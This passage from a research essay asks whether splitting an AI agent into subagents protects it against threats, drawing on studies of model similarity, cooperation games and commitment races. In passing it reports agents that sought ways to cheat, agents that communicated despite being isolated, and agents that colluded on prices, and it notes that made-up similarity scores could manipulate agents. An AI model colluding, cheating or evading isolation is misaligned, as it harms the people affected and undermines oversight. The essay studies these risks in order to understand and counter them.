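When Alice needed ten payments and each victim independently had a 10 percent chance of refusing, she got all ten only 35 percent of the time. If the victims were copies of Bob that always reached the same decision, she would get all ten 90 percent of the time, the same as with a single Bob. If Bob runs on a publicly available model, Alice may also be able to test threats on her own copy until she finds one that works, and that threat will probably work on most of his copies.

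*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly copies of the same model answer questions. The study asked 16 models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as naming any city or colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match or avoid an unseen partner's answer. Each model's partner was a copy of itself.

| Task | Two copies of a model agree | Two people agree |
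|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match the partner | 72% | 31% |
| Avoid the partner's answer | 27% | 4% |

Copies therefore have trouble doing different things even when they try. If five payments will satisfy Alice, ten copies that cannot communicate may struggle to settle on five payers. The difficulty varied widely between models: when trying to differ, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for two copies of Gemma 3 27B. Models did better when the researchers told them to write out a long list of answers and pick one at random.

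Bob can avoid this particular problem by numbering his subagents and having the first five pay, but numbering them doesn't stop all ten from finding the same threat convincing.

Running the agents on different models should help, though perhaps not enough. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of copies, but they still gave the same answer 36 percent of the time when they had no reason to match. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that neither mixing models nor adding randomness to their answers removed the risks of correlated errors and converging preferences.

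Conversation can make agents more alike. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compared groups of agents that exchanged opinions with the same agents working alone. The groups ended up more extreme, and in 53 runs every agent that held a position finished on the same side. Anthropic saw similar conformity in its own experiments. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all adopted the same strategy and then all defected at once. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies.

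Splitting can also leave each of Bob's subagents with only part of what Bob knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the decisive facts among the agents. A single agent with all the facts almost never chose wrongly, but groups of Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36 percent. If only one of Bob's subagents has evidence that Alice is bluffing, the rest may give in anyway.

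In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), Anderson describes two ways many agents can go wrong together. An idea can spread from one agent to the next, or something in their shared environment can affect them all. He therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from a different family. The incidents don't show how strongly ideas spread between agents, because the agents that joined in had probably already been looking for ways to cheat and may have been easy to influence. Agents that were meant to stay isolated have also found ways to communicate, so running subagents on separate machines does not guarantee that they decide independently.

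The copies' similarity would help if it led them all to refuse. Anthropic's pricing experiments suggest that agents can follow a common policy. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and without one they still matched one another's prices to the penny. But a minimum price benefits every seller that keeps to it, whereas a policy of refusal can leave the subagent that Alice decides to punish much worse off.

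### Copies in games about shared money

The closest thing to a joint demand on copies is a version of the climate game that Milinski's students played. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six copies of the same model play it under the same rules, with units in place of euros. The risk that the copies would lose their remaining units if they missed the target ranged from zero to 100%, and the researchers ran 110 games with each model.

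| Model | Average payment per copy when there was no risk | Games in which the group reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% |

Four of the five models paid about 20 units, an equal share of the target, at every level of risk above zero. People in the original experiment responded more to the risk. Half of their groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, but none did when it was 10 percent. At 10 percent, a player who pays nothing keeps 36 of the 40 units on average, while one who pays a full share keeps at most 20. Copies like these might pay Alice in full for a threat she would carry out only one time in ten. Three of the models usually answered correctly when the researchers asked which choice earned more, but they kept paying.

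The Qwen3 copies almost always missed the target, but this wouldn't protect anyone. They typically paid two units in each of the first nine rounds, and then nearly all of them paid nothing in the last, so they handed over about nine-tenths of the demand. They skipped the final payment as often when it was needed as when it wasn't, so they don't seem to have been deliberately relying on the others. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target every time, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3 agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. A threatener who kept the money would lose little from the shortfall, while the victims could lose everything they had left.

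Clear instructions made some difference to how much the agents paid. When the researchers told them that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk, and Luna paid 7.7 units at a risk of 10 percent compared with 20.1 at 90 percent. But Bob should be careful about which subagents he keeps. Those that pay least into the pool end the game with the most money on average, so copying the richest subagents favours those that contribute less. In a simulated population of six agents that imitated higher earners, groups met the target 47 percent of the time at a risk of 90 percent, compared with 76 percent for groups in which the researchers chose the model at random.

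Agents may also behave differently if they know they are facing copies. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four copies of a model play a public goods game for 20 rounds, with 10 points each per round to keep or contribute. They told some groups that the other players were the same model, and others only that they were AI agents. When told they were facing the same model, Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to put the group first contributed up to 2.5 points more per round, and Llama 4 with selfish instructions stopped contributing sooner. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant, and these are older models. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which also tested older models, found that those trained to reason at length before answering were more inclined to free-ride.

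Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Six of the nine always defected at zero similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, with most of the change happening by 60 to 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when the similarity was 80 percent, but it never cooperated when told that the other player was identical.

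This is some evidence that models can act on the correlated reasoning that would let copies refuse together. But cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, which is discouraging for a group of ten. Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores that came from random coin tosses. If Alice wanted ten payments, she could try to use a made-up score to reassure her victims that they all think alike. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use false scores to manipulate agents.

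### Instructions that a threatener can inspect

Bob could address both the subagents' similarity and his power to overrule them by giving up control of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, mentions subagents bound to auditable instructions as one way for an AI to make a credible commitment. Alice could read the instructions, work out that a threat would lose money, and leave the subagents alone.

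Letting Alice read the subagents' instructions has a drawback if the subagents follow different rules. Seven subagents that refuse to pay can protect three that would pay only if Alice doesn't know which are which, and she would learn this from the published instructions. Bob could publish a rule that every subagent decides by a random draw, but Alice would then have to trust that the draw was fair.

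Splitting may add little protection. If Bob can bind ten subagents never to pay, he can presumably bind himself in the same way, and a single victim who can't pay is as safe as ten. Separate subagents are useful if he wants to bind only part of his money and keep the rest free for emergencies, or doesn't want to commit everything to one policy.

Alice can use the same technology. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of something they both want. If checking the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done.

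The same can happen with a threat. Suppose Bob binds his subagents to refuse and Alice binds an agent to press the button after any refusal, each at a random moment in the same 24 hours. Each needs an hour to verify what the other has done, and whoever verifies the other's commitment before making their own gives way. They have about an 8 percent chance of committing within an hour of each other, in which case Bob loses $10,000. Alice has a 46 percent chance of committing first by more than an hour, in which case Bob pays her $1,000. His average loss is about $1,275, more than the $1,000 he would lose if he had planned to pay. If verification took half an hour, his average loss would fall to about $892.

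Making the commitments conditional doesn't obviously solve this. Each side could promise to back down if it discovered that the other had made an incompatible commitment. But according to the agenda, an opponent who knew this could make a high demand and wait, so each side may prefer an unconditional commitment.

The agenda mainly proposes making clashes less destructive. One method is a surrogate goal, an extra goal added to attract threats. Bob could have his subagents respond to a threat by Alice to burn $500 of her own money exactly as they would to a threat to press the button. Carrying out either threat would cost Alice $500, so if she believes the instructions, she has no reason to prefer the button. If the subagents refuse and she burns her money, Bob loses nothing. In the example with an hour's delay, his average loss would drop from $1,275 to $459.

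That assumes neither side becomes more aggressive once clashes are less harmful, which the agenda treats as an open problem. The order of commitments may also matter, since surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. If Bob rushed to bind ten subagents to refuse everything, he might rule out an arrangement that would have protected him better.

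Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build surrogate goals into language models, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Explaining the idea in the model's instructions worked poorly. Extra training worked much better, as did having the model translate the threat to burn money into an ordinary threat and then answer that version without seeing the original. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

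### A direct test

Oesterheld and colleagues' preliminary trials also show that models can react inconsistently to threats. Some models seemed never to give in. Even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions before they could test anything else. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) know of no earlier study specifically of coercion between AI agents. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, they found that threats influenced other agents less than persuasion or deception did.

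There appears to be no published experiment that divides one AI victim into several and then threatens it. Such an experiment could build on Huynh and colleagues' game, with a threatener in place of the disaster. The victims' side would always own $10,000, but the researchers would vary who held it:

- one agent
- ten copies with a common account
- ten copies with separate accounts
- ten different models with separate accounts
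- ten subagents with fixed instructions that the threatener can read

Comparing copies that share an account with copies that don't would show whether separate stakes matter. Comparing copies of one model with a group of different models would give some idea of how much the copies' similarity matters, although the different models would also vary in ability.

The threatener would be another agent with its own money. It would choose whether to make a threat, how much to demand, and whether to make one joint demand or ten separate ones. If refused, it would decide whether to pay to carry out the punishment. In some games the researchers would choose the type of demand themselves, to test whether splitting helps against joint demands even if a threatener that could choose would avoid them. They would also have to keep the cost per dollar destroyed constant. Otherwise splitting might seem to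 work only because ten attacks cost more than one.

The same agents should play several rounds, so that refusals can discourage later threats. The researchers would need to record how many threats are made and how much money the threatener collects and destroys. Counting only the threats could mislead them, because if ten victims together receive half as many threats as a single victim but lose four times as much to each threat, they lose twice as much in total.

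A reliable result would take more games than these studies often use. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 30 percent in the share of games with a threat, the researchers would need about 93 games per condition. Huynh and colleagues used ten. Some games should include threats that are pointless or that the threatener can't carry out, because an agent that pays in those games isn't weighing the danger. The researchers should also vary how they describe the copies to one another, given how differently Sol treated a fork and a continuation.
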